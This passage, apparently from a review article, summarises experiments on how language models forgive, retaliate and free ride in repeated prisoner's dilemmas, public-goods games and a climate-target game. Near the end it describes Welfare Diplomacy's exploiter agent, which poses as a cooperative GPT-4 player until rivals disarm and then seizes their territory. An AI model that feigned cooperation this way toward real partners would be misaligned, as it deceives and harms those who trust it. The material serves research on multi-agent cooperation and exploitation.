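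The 75% tournament is the only one in which a model was wiped out, and Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to GPT-4o mini's persistent cooperation while Gemini switched to near-constant defection. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because GPT-4o mini was hurt mostly by cooperating in the first round, not by forgiving defections. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most ended after the opening move, in which GPT-4o mini cooperated and got nothing from the defectors. In the few matches that continued after a partner exploited it, it retaliated five times out of six. At δ = 0.25, a defector earns 5 points against a cooperator in the first round, while mutual cooperation earns each player only 4 over an average match, so even grim trigger can't deter defection. The only way to avoid exploitation in such a game is to open by defecting, as Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat (which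 defects first and then copies its partner) did.

### The reasons the models gave

Two other language models labeled a tenth of the explanations by whether they discussed the opponent's likely behavior. After a defection, Gemini retaliated 97% of the time when its explanation discussed this and 85% of the time when it didn't. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 76% and 0%, although the 0% is based on only about 23 explanations. The two labelers disagreed on 13% of the cases, partly because one counted any mention of the opponent's past moves and the other counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy.

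Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the reasoning shapes the decision. This is plausible because the model writes the explanation first and the move has to follow from it. But the same correlation would appear if the model were already inclined to retaliate and wrote about the opponent for that reason.

In one case, OpenAI's model cooperated again just after the random player had defected, explaining that both sides had cooperated in all four rounds so far. This counts as forgiveness in the statistics, but the model had misread the history. Such errors were rare.

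### Five models, one round at a time

The next table shows how many times in 50 trials each model in Pal and colleagues' study cooperated when the prompt described only the previous round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt didn't mention when the game would end.

| Model | Opening move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
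| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Four of the five models always defected after being exploited. Llama was the exception, but once the prompt stated a stopping probability, none of the five cooperated after being exploited in any of 1,000 trials, with stopping probabilities from 1% to 50%. All five are unforgiving by this measure, but they differ greatly in how they respond to mutual defection (last column). GPT-4o never leaves it, while Claude and GPT-5 leave it at the first opportunity. Gemini's pattern is a hesitant version of win-stay-lose-shift, and GPT-5's lies between that strategy and Forgiver.

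Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers fairly repeatable, so a count of 0 or 50 out of 50 trials mostly shows that a model gives the same answer to the same prompt. Describing the same situation differently can change the answer, as it did when they described the last two rounds. GPT-5 still retaliated after an unprovoked defection, but if it had exploited the partner the round before, it accepted the partner's retaliation and cooperated in 46 of 50 trials. This would stop the kind of feud in which two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Llama now forgave a first defection after mutual cooperation in 38 of 50 trials, but never forgave two in a row.

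Claude forgave 63% of betrayals in the tournament and none in these counts, but the models and measurements differ, so the figures don't show that Claude became less forgiving. Pal and colleagues note that the tournament models saw up to 20 rounds of history, so each percentage is an average over many different situations rather than a strategy that a model follows. A 16% rate could mean that GPT-4o mini forgives at random about one time in six, or that it always forgives certain partners and never forgives others. An opponent could exploit the second pattern much more easily, by behaving like a partner the model forgives.

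### Measured forgiveness against the limit

The formula from the previous section gives the highest rate at which generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that rate is 26% when a match has a 10% chance of ending each round and 11% when the chance is 25%. When the chance is 75%, no rate is safe.

GPT-4o mini exceeded this limit in two tournaments, and Claude far exceeded it in one. But the formula assumes that the player always returns to cooperation after retaliating against a partner that is now cooperating, and neither model did so reliably. It also uses a single rate for both kinds of defection. A fairer test is to treat all four measured probabilities as a memory-one strategy and calculate what the best opponent would earn against it. The next table shows the results, assuming that the model opens by cooperating and ignoring the cap of 30 rounds.

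| Model and tournament | Forgiveness after being exploited | Limit for generous tit-for-tat | Constant defector's points | Points for mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 16% | 26% | 17.7 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 19% | 11% | 10.0 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini, models | 47% | 26% | 23.7 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 3% | 26% | 16.7 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 2% | 11% | 9.1 | 12 |
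| Gemini 2.5 Flash, models | 9% | 26% | 19.0 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, models | 63% | 26% | 33.0 | 30 |

Claude is the only model that an opponent can gain by exploiting. The best strategy against it is to defect in every round, which earns the opponent about 3 points more than mutual cooperation and leaves Claude with about 4 points instead of the 10 it could have secured. Against the other two models, an opponent does best by cooperating throughout. This holds for GPT-4o mini even at 47% because it is slow to resume cooperating once it retaliates. In that tournament, after defecting against a partner that cooperated, it cooperated in the next round only 32% of the time, so a partner that defects once and then cooperates can expect several bad rounds. These results depend on treating the averages as strategies, and an opponent that knew which histories lead GPT-4o mini to cooperate after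 a defection might do better.

A constant defector's success depends on two numbers. Call the model's chance of cooperating after being exploited b, and its chance of cooperating after mutual defection d. In a long game, the share of rounds in which the model cooperates with a constant defector settles at

d/(1 − b + d).

If b and d both equal q, the share is q, as it is for generous tit-for-tat. But a model with b = 0 and d = 1 cooperates half the time, even though it retaliates after every betrayal.

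Claude Sonnet 4 defects after a partner exploits it but cooperates again after both players defect, which loses it points in some games. Pal and colleagues also tried payoffs of T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, raising x from 0 to 10 to make defection more tempting. Claude's strategy stayed the same for every x below 10. At x = 8, a partner that always defects alternates between 18 and 8 points against Claude and averages 13 a round, when cooperating would earn it 10. Claude averages 4, half of what it would get by always defecting. A test that measured only how Claude responds to being exploited would find no forgiveness.

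Llama's forgiveness varied with x, but not in a way that protected it from exploitation. In an endless game with these payoffs, the limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat is 1 − x/10, which falls steadily as x rises and defection becomes more tempting.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
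| Llama's cooperation after being exploited | 86% | 26% | 60% | 34% | 10% | 34% | 36% | 44% | 34% |

Llama is over the limit from x = 7 on. At x = 8, each of a million random opponents earned more against Llama's strategy than the strategy earned against itself. At x = 3, Llama's rate of 60% is under the limit of 70%, but a constant defector would still earn 10.14 points a round, slightly more than the 10 for mutual cooperation. This is because Llama also cooperated in all 50 trials after mutual defection, so it would cooperate with a constant defector in 71% of rounds. If Llama had cooperated only 60% of the time after mutual defection too, the defector would have earned 9.

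### Models from 2026

Newer models look less forgiving, but the available figures combine cases where the model itself had cooperated with cases where it had defected. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often a model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected.

| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
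|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The two small GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defected whatever the opponent did, so there was little cooperation to exploit. The study classes the two Claude models as close to tit-for-tat. The Gemini 3 models reciprocated cooperation but almost never forgave defection, and the study calls them "grudgeholders".

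This distinction is less certain than it sounds. Tit-for-tat differs from grim trigger in resuming cooperation when a partner that defected starts to cooperate again, but the first column combines those rounds with ordinary mutual cooperation. The study also suggests that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections prevents a single defection from leading to permanent mutual defection. This would be true in a long enough game, but at 4.5% a round the model would take 22 rounds on average to cooperate first.

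A model can also have a low combined rate even if it often forgives. For example, a model might forgive half of the defections that exploit it but never cooperate after mutual defection. Over 30 rounds against a constant defector, it would forgive once on average and then defect until the end. Its combined rate would be one in 29, or 3.4%, lower than either Claude model's.

The test program can also affect how many defections are recorded. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in ten-round games against scripted opponents, including one that always defected. If a model twice fails to give a readable answer, the program records a defection for it, so formatting errors after a betrayal would look the same as retaliation.

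## Why studies of the same game disagree about forgiveness

Studies of the same game can disagree about how forgiving models are because they test different models or set up the game differently. Akata's and Fontana's teams used different models and different setups. Other experiments change one condition at a time, but most measure how often models cooperate overall rather than how they respond to a defection.

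### Whether the end is known

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models under the same conditions as an earlier experiment with people, with payoffs of T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. Some games had a stated length of one, two or four rounds. In the others, the prompt gave the probability of another round, set so that the games had the same lengths on average. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

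| What the players knew | People | Six models, average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 30.5% | 3.1% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 3.1% |
| 50% chance | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% | 9.0% |
| 75% chance | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 4.3% |

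A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game of exactly one round. People treated the two alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time in the one-round version and 100% of the time in the version with no chance of a second round. In the latter, a partner who defected would have earned 100 points and left Claude with 10, and Claude could not have retaliated. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models cooperate more when the prompt mentions the future, even if no future round is possible. The effect appeared mainly in the two Claude models in the study. The other four models averaged about 9% cooperation in both versions.

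Cooperation can also last when models don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds and could exchange messages. They saw the current round number but not the total, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The paper's first version compared this result with what backward induction predicts, but the revised version withdrew the comparison because the models didn't know the game's length.

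When models know the length of the game, they differ in whether they cooperate in the last round. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. It rarely cooperated after its partner defected, so most of that cooperation must have been with partners that had just cooperated. Such a partner could have defected in the last round without risking retaliation.

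There is less evidence on forgiveness itself. Llama 3.3 stopped forgiving when Pal and colleagues told it the probability that the game would stop. In the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, a higher chance of the game ending made Google's model slightly less forgiving and OpenAI's slightly more forgiving. Information about when a game will end can therefore change how a model treats a defector, but the direction of the change differs between models.

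### Whether the partners will meet again

Uncertainty about when a game will end deters defection only if the same two players may meet again. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They kept the partner the same in one condition, and in the other they told the model in its prompt that its partner would keep changing. In an earlier experiment with these payoffs, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with reshuffled partners.

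Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with reshuffled partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Several models had cooperation rates above 80% with reshuffled partners.

An agent that cooperates at the same rate whether or not it will meet its partner again is easy to exploit. A player who defects for 100 rounds against one tit-for-tat partner earns 103 points, compared with 300 for cooperating. But a defector who gets a new partner each round never faces anyone it has already exploited. If every partner cooperates, it earns 400 points and they get nothing. Their willingness to retaliate doesn't matter unless later partners can see the defector's record. With these payoffs, constant defection earns more than mutual cooperation whenever strangers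 cooperate more than two thirds of the time. At the human rate of 28.5%, it would earn only about 186 points.

No partner exploited Qwen in the experiment. It scored 300 points with reshuffled partners, exactly the score for mutual cooperation. The reshuffled condition changed the prospect of meeting again, but it also removed the history of the partner's moves and used an opponent without memory. Newer models may be more guarded with strangers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first.

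### How much history the model sees

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other, and repeated each combination three times. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to 500 rounds. The models reasoned in writing before each move. By the researchers' count, cooperation stayed high at every history length in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and longer histories reduced cooperation in the other 18.

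The table shows cooperation rates for some of these combinations.

| Game and model | Last 2 rounds visible | Last 10 | Last 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, each of the other five | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
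| Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a longer history hurt only two of the seven models. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, dropped sharply from an average of 189 points a round to 114, where constant cooperation scores 200 and constant defection 100. Declines were more common in the trust game, where defecting on a cooperator can earn twice as much as mutual cooperation (20 points against 10). The count of 18 also includes some small effects, such as the fall in Mistral's cooperation in the trust game from 38% to 35%.

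A longer visible history makes it harder to recover from a run of defections. Suppose two copies of a model have been defecting for a long time and then both cooperate twice. If they can see only the last two rounds, they see only cooperation, but if they can see the last 80, they still see 78 rounds of defection. Gemma's written reasoning in the trust game fits this account. With two rounds visible, it returned to cooperation in round three to disrupt a run of defections. With 80 visible, it noted in round 256 that its partner kept defecting and decided to do the same.

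Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation declined because of the content of the history or its length. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less when they kept more of the real rounds. The length of the prompt therefore can't explain the decline by itself. But this doesn't show that the models were overreacting to the real history, because a sensible player would also trust a partner that had cooperated 78 times more than one that had defected 78 times.

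A longer memory can also protect a model from exploitation. When two copies of Llama 4 Scout played the trust game, the copy that saw two rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time and the copy that saw 80 cooperated 4.2% of the time. The short-memory copy was better at restoring cooperation, but it was easier to exploit, since it must have cooperated while its partner defected in at least 28% of rounds.

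The researchers also trained Mistral on reasoning from the public-goods game about the long-term benefits of cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They chose the training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Mistral only played against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether a constant defector could exploit it.

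Showing a model more of the game's history sometimes makes it more forgiving. Llama 2 kept defecting against an opponent that always defected when Fontana and colleagues showed it only ten rounds, but it drifted back to cooperating when they showed it the whole game.

### Roles and goals in the prompt

Prompts often give a model a character or a goal as well as the rules. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, studied this with three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three descriptions for each of five roles, such as "a ruthless equities trader" for the competitive role and a selfless philanthropist for the altruistic one. They also varied details such as capitalization and the names of the moves. Every version of the prompt told the model to earn money for itself. Each game lasted six rounds, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0.

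Averaged over all partners, the cooperation rate was 67% for the altruistic role, 62% for the cooperative role, 56% for the control group, 41% for the selfish role and 34% for the competitive role. The partners were scripts that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat with either a cooperative or a defecting first move.

Phelps and Russell expected the model in the cooperative role to act much like tit-for-tat, but it forgave constant defectors more than predicted. It cooperated with them about as often as with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting. Only the tit-for-tat partner would have returned its cooperation, so the model was not forgiving more when forgiveness could restore cooperation.

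The altruistic role was the most exploitable. Under this role, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. At a 75% rate, a constant defector earns 6 points a round, one more than it would under mutual cooperation, while the model earns 0.75 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. The two earlier versions, given the same role, cooperated significantly less with uncooperative partners. Updating a model can therefore change how a role prompt affects its forgiveness.

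The story used to present the game also affects how much a model cooperates. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate when the prisoner's dilemma was a conversation between friends, and at the minimum rate when it was set in business, environmental policy or a workplace team. In the study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 still refused to forgive after most changes of wording, but those changes may not have included the one that would have affected it most.

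In *SODE* (2026), telling a reasoning model to consider the long run made its cooperation with a generous partner higher and more stable. The same kind of prompt barely changed the behavior of a model trained only to follow instructions.

### Reasoning before the move

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, this made the clearest difference when models could not see any history. The seven models cooperated 43% of the time on average when they reasoned first, and 97% when they answered immediately. With no past moves to respond to, the models mostly reasoned that defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, even though the prompt stated that another round was very likely.

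Reasoning also often worsened the effect of a long history. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 6.9% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it. But even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25% as the visible history grew, and GPT-OSS-120B cooperated less in the trust game without reasoning (1.6%) than with it (7.3%).

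Models trained to reason at length are usually harder to exploit, but they also miss out on cooperation. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in less than 10% of rounds in every condition Zheng and colleagues tried, including those where cooperation could have benefited them. In *SODE*, reasoning models facing an extortionate partner mostly ended up near mutual defection, while instruction-following models' results varied more. The difference may be smaller among the latest models, since Tewolde and colleagues found that these models defect in single-round games even without reasoning.

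In the best-known case of an unforgiving model, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 answer with a single letter, so written reasoning can't explain why it retaliated.

### The provider and generation of the model

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the broadest comparison of models, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models performed similarly in games that reward coordination or anticipating an opponent. For example, their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. They differed much more in games that pit self-interest against cooperation, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

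Cooperation also changed a great deal between generations, in different directions for different companies. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that replaced one model with its successor could get an agent that behaves very differently, even if both were equally good at predicting what an opponent would do.

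The study concludes that the provider predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation does. But knowing the provider helps little for OpenAI and Google, because each company's models cover most of the range of cooperation rates. Anthropic's models are more consistent: its two Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models about 70%.

Some of that gap between Haiku and the larger models may come from differences in their opponents. The nine most advanced models in the study played only against scripts, once for each combination of game and script. The other 16, including Haiku, also played against one another, and some of those opponents almost always defected. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less against such opponents, even if its strategy is no different.

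Results for the same model also vary widely. The study reports that Llama 3.3 cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. Pal and colleagues found that the model always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and Liu and colleagues found that it cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma if it could see any history. The study's figures combine ten games and include rounds after Llama itself had defected, which may explain part of the gap. The study calls this pattern exploitable because defecting against Llama earns more than cooperating. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector would earn only about 1.9 points a round, well below the 3 for mutual cooperation.

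### The two early studies again

Several of these causes can't explain why GPT-4 looked so unforgiving in Akata's study while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 looked so forgiving in Fontana's. Both teams told the models exactly how long the game would last, although it lasted ten rounds in Akata's study and 100 in Fontana's. The models also saw similar amounts of history, because Akata's game had at most nine past rounds to show and Fontana's team showed only the last ten.

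The choice of model best explains the disagreement, since Llama 2 was tolerant in both studies. Later comparisons often find differences between models as large as the one between Llama 2 and GPT-4. Prompt wording probably contributed too, since GPT-4 did forgive when Akata and colleagues warned it that the other player might make mistakes. The amount of history the model could see explains only a difference within Fontana's study in how Llama 2 treated a player that always defected.

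It remains unclear how the opponent affects forgiveness. A partner that defects once and then cooperates from then on gives a model repeated evidence that it is safe to forgive. A partner that defects at random in 20% of rounds never gives that assurance, yet Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave it. No study appears to have tested the same models against both kinds of partner, so it isn't known whether GPT-4 would have been as harsh with a mostly cooperative random partner. Fontana and colleagues list as limitations that they used only random opponents and one set of payoffs.

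It is also unclear why the models differ. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are both Meta models and played under identical conditions in Fontana's study, yet only Llama 2 was forgiving, so something in how Meta built or trained them must be responsible. Finding the cause would require varying only a model's original training, which none of these experiments did.

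## Free riders and broken announcements in groups of models

In a public-goods game, a contributor who withholds in response to a free rider also hurts the other contributors. In the earlier example, with four players, 10 points each and a pot that doubles, the free rider loses 5 points and so does each of the other two contributors, so two thirds of the harm falls on players who did nothing wrong. In a group of seven, that share would be five sixths. The other contributors may also mistake the response for more free riding.

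If all three contributors retaliate together by withholding, the free rider falls from 25 points to 10, but each contributor also falls from 15 to 10. They recover this loss only if the free rider starts contributing. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player raises its own score by retaliating against a partner that always defects.

A strict rule can still deter free riding. If everyone stops contributing for good after any member free rides, a selfish player does at least as well by contributing when δ is at least (25 − 20)/(25 − 10), or one third. But a single mistake then ends cooperation for all four. A softer rule is to keep contributing as long as at least two others did. Cooperation then survives a mistake, but one member can free ride forever and gain 5 points a round over mutual cooperation. A second free rider would eliminate that gain, since two free riders get 20 points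 each, the same as under full cooperation.

### Sanctions against individuals

A group can avoid much of this difficulty if its members can punish or reward each other directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would use this power. Seven copies of one model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, and each group had its own pot. After contributing, every agent received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

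A free rider among six full contributors earns 47.4 tokens from the first stage of this game, compared with 32 if it had contributed everything. The other six can wipe out that 15.4-token gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free rider. However, the agents' identifying numbers changed every round, so members could punish free riding they had just seen but couldn't track a repeat offender.

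The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment that inspired the design. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
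| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

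The models in the bottom five rows were trained to reason before answering, and all of them contributed less than the other four. But only the two o1 models free rode most of the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others come from five each.

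Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for rewards raises doubts about whether they understand deterrence. The preference is weak evidence that they don't, because the groups that punished least had no free riders to punish. Every group also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show what a Llama group would do if an o1-mini agent joined it.

Punishment can also reduce what agents earn. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 47.5 tokens a round, but they earned 37. Punishment must account for the difference, because rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. The agents would have earned more, 40 tokens a round, if they had all free ridden and punished no one.

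### When reasoning models join the group

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put the two kinds of model in the same group. They used the four-player game described above, giving each player 100 points to contribute in full or keep. They first ran a single round, 100 times per model. The table shows how often each company's model contributed, with and without built-in reasoning.

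| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning lowered contributions in each pair, though hardly at all for Claude. Prompting GPT-4o to reason also lowered its contributions, from 96% of the time when it answered directly to 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut its contributions by more than half. The models played a single round, in which keeping their points always earned more points than contributing them, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would fail to sustain cooperation in a longer game.

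The reasoning models were less willing to punish in some cases, but not all. In one game, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a stranger who had robbed someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished the thief slightly more often than its non-reasoning model did.

For the repeated version, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with every mix of GPT-4o and o1 and ran each mix 100 times, with ten rounds per run. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, and each prompt reported only the previous round. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, close to the maximum of 4,000 if the figure is the whole group's earnings beyond what it was given. Groups of four o1 agents earned 740 on average.

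In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. Whether it also earned more than it would have under mutual cooperation depends on the number of o1 agents. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. At those rates, an o1 agent would average about 195 points in the first round and a GPT-4o agent about 120, while each would earn 200 if all four contributed. If the rates were the same in a group with one o1 agent and three GPT-4o agents, the o1 agent would average about 233 points and each GPT-4o agent about 158.

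GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. This limits how much a free rider can gain. The o1 agents began to contribute more, but not enough to make up the difference, and overall cooperation in the evenly split groups ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their groupmates, but the group's total earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose.

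### A target the whole group must reach

Contributing the same amount every round can look like cooperation even when it helps nobody. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game first used to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose what they have left with probability p.

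An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. A group that wants the highest expected total gains from reaching the target only when p is above one half. At p = 0, contributing only wastes units. The researchers tested five models in groups of copies and also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the model can't reach the target alone, and if they always give 4, the pool reaches the target without the model. The best contribution is therefore zero in every column of the table.

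| Model | Copies of itself, no risk | Partners that give nothing | Partners that always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The figures in the last two columns are a little harsh, since a model doesn't know at first what its partners will do. That uncertainty doesn't explain contributions made after the outcome was already certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna made almost no such contributions, while Qwen and Grok made 8 to 16 units' worth per game. Some of these may be due to arithmetic errors, since Huynh and colleagues didn't show the models the running total.

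The title slightly overstates the finding. For every model except Grok, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions when partners gave a fixed amount, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. These models therefore responded to the other players, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. They played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best play was the equal split they tended to choose anyway. When asked which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but then contributed nearly the same amount at every level.

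Other players can easily take advantage of a player's fixed habit, but this doesn't always leave that player worse off. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, half its equal share. Grok usually contributes about 35 units when it plays copies of itself, and five players giving that much pass the target by a wide margin. Luna was free riding, but the Grok agents would have wasted the same units even if Luna had contributed its full share.

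Qwen caused more harm while gaining less. It typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If its five partners each gave exactly their share, the pool ended at 118, short of the target. Qwen kept 2 extra units, but when p is 0.9, missing the target cut its expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2 and each partner's from 20 to 2. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, while groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in 11 of 30 games.

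Within any one group, the player who contributes less finishes ahead of the others, as Qwen does in this example. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents copied whichever model was earning more. In a population of six, copying favored Qwen, and at p = 0.9 groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if one picked a model at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. A developer who compares agents only with others in the same small group could therefore choose a free rider.

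### Trusting hostile neighbors

GovSim (2024), an early simulation of groups of language models, used older and simpler agents that took from a common resource instead of contributing to one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe its smaller models as using up the resource despite good intentions. Such a failure of restraint can happen without anyone setting out to exploit the group.

An even earlier study, *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), built opponents to exploit cooperative agents. It adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries exchange private messages and then move their armies and fleets. In this version, a country's points each year equal its number of supply centers (key territories) minus its number of military units. All seven do well if they disarm together, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

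These players can target their retaliation, unlike contributors to a common pot, because they can seize an aggressor's territory without attacking anyone else. Mukobi and colleagues prove that early disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game, provided the other countries coordinate to punish any country that breaks the peace.

Their exploiter starts as an ordinary GPT-4 agent. Once the other countries have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, a program trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy takes over and captures territory. GPT-4 takes control again when the exploiter has captured more than ten centers or only two years remain, so it can disarm and collect points. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but that worked much less well.

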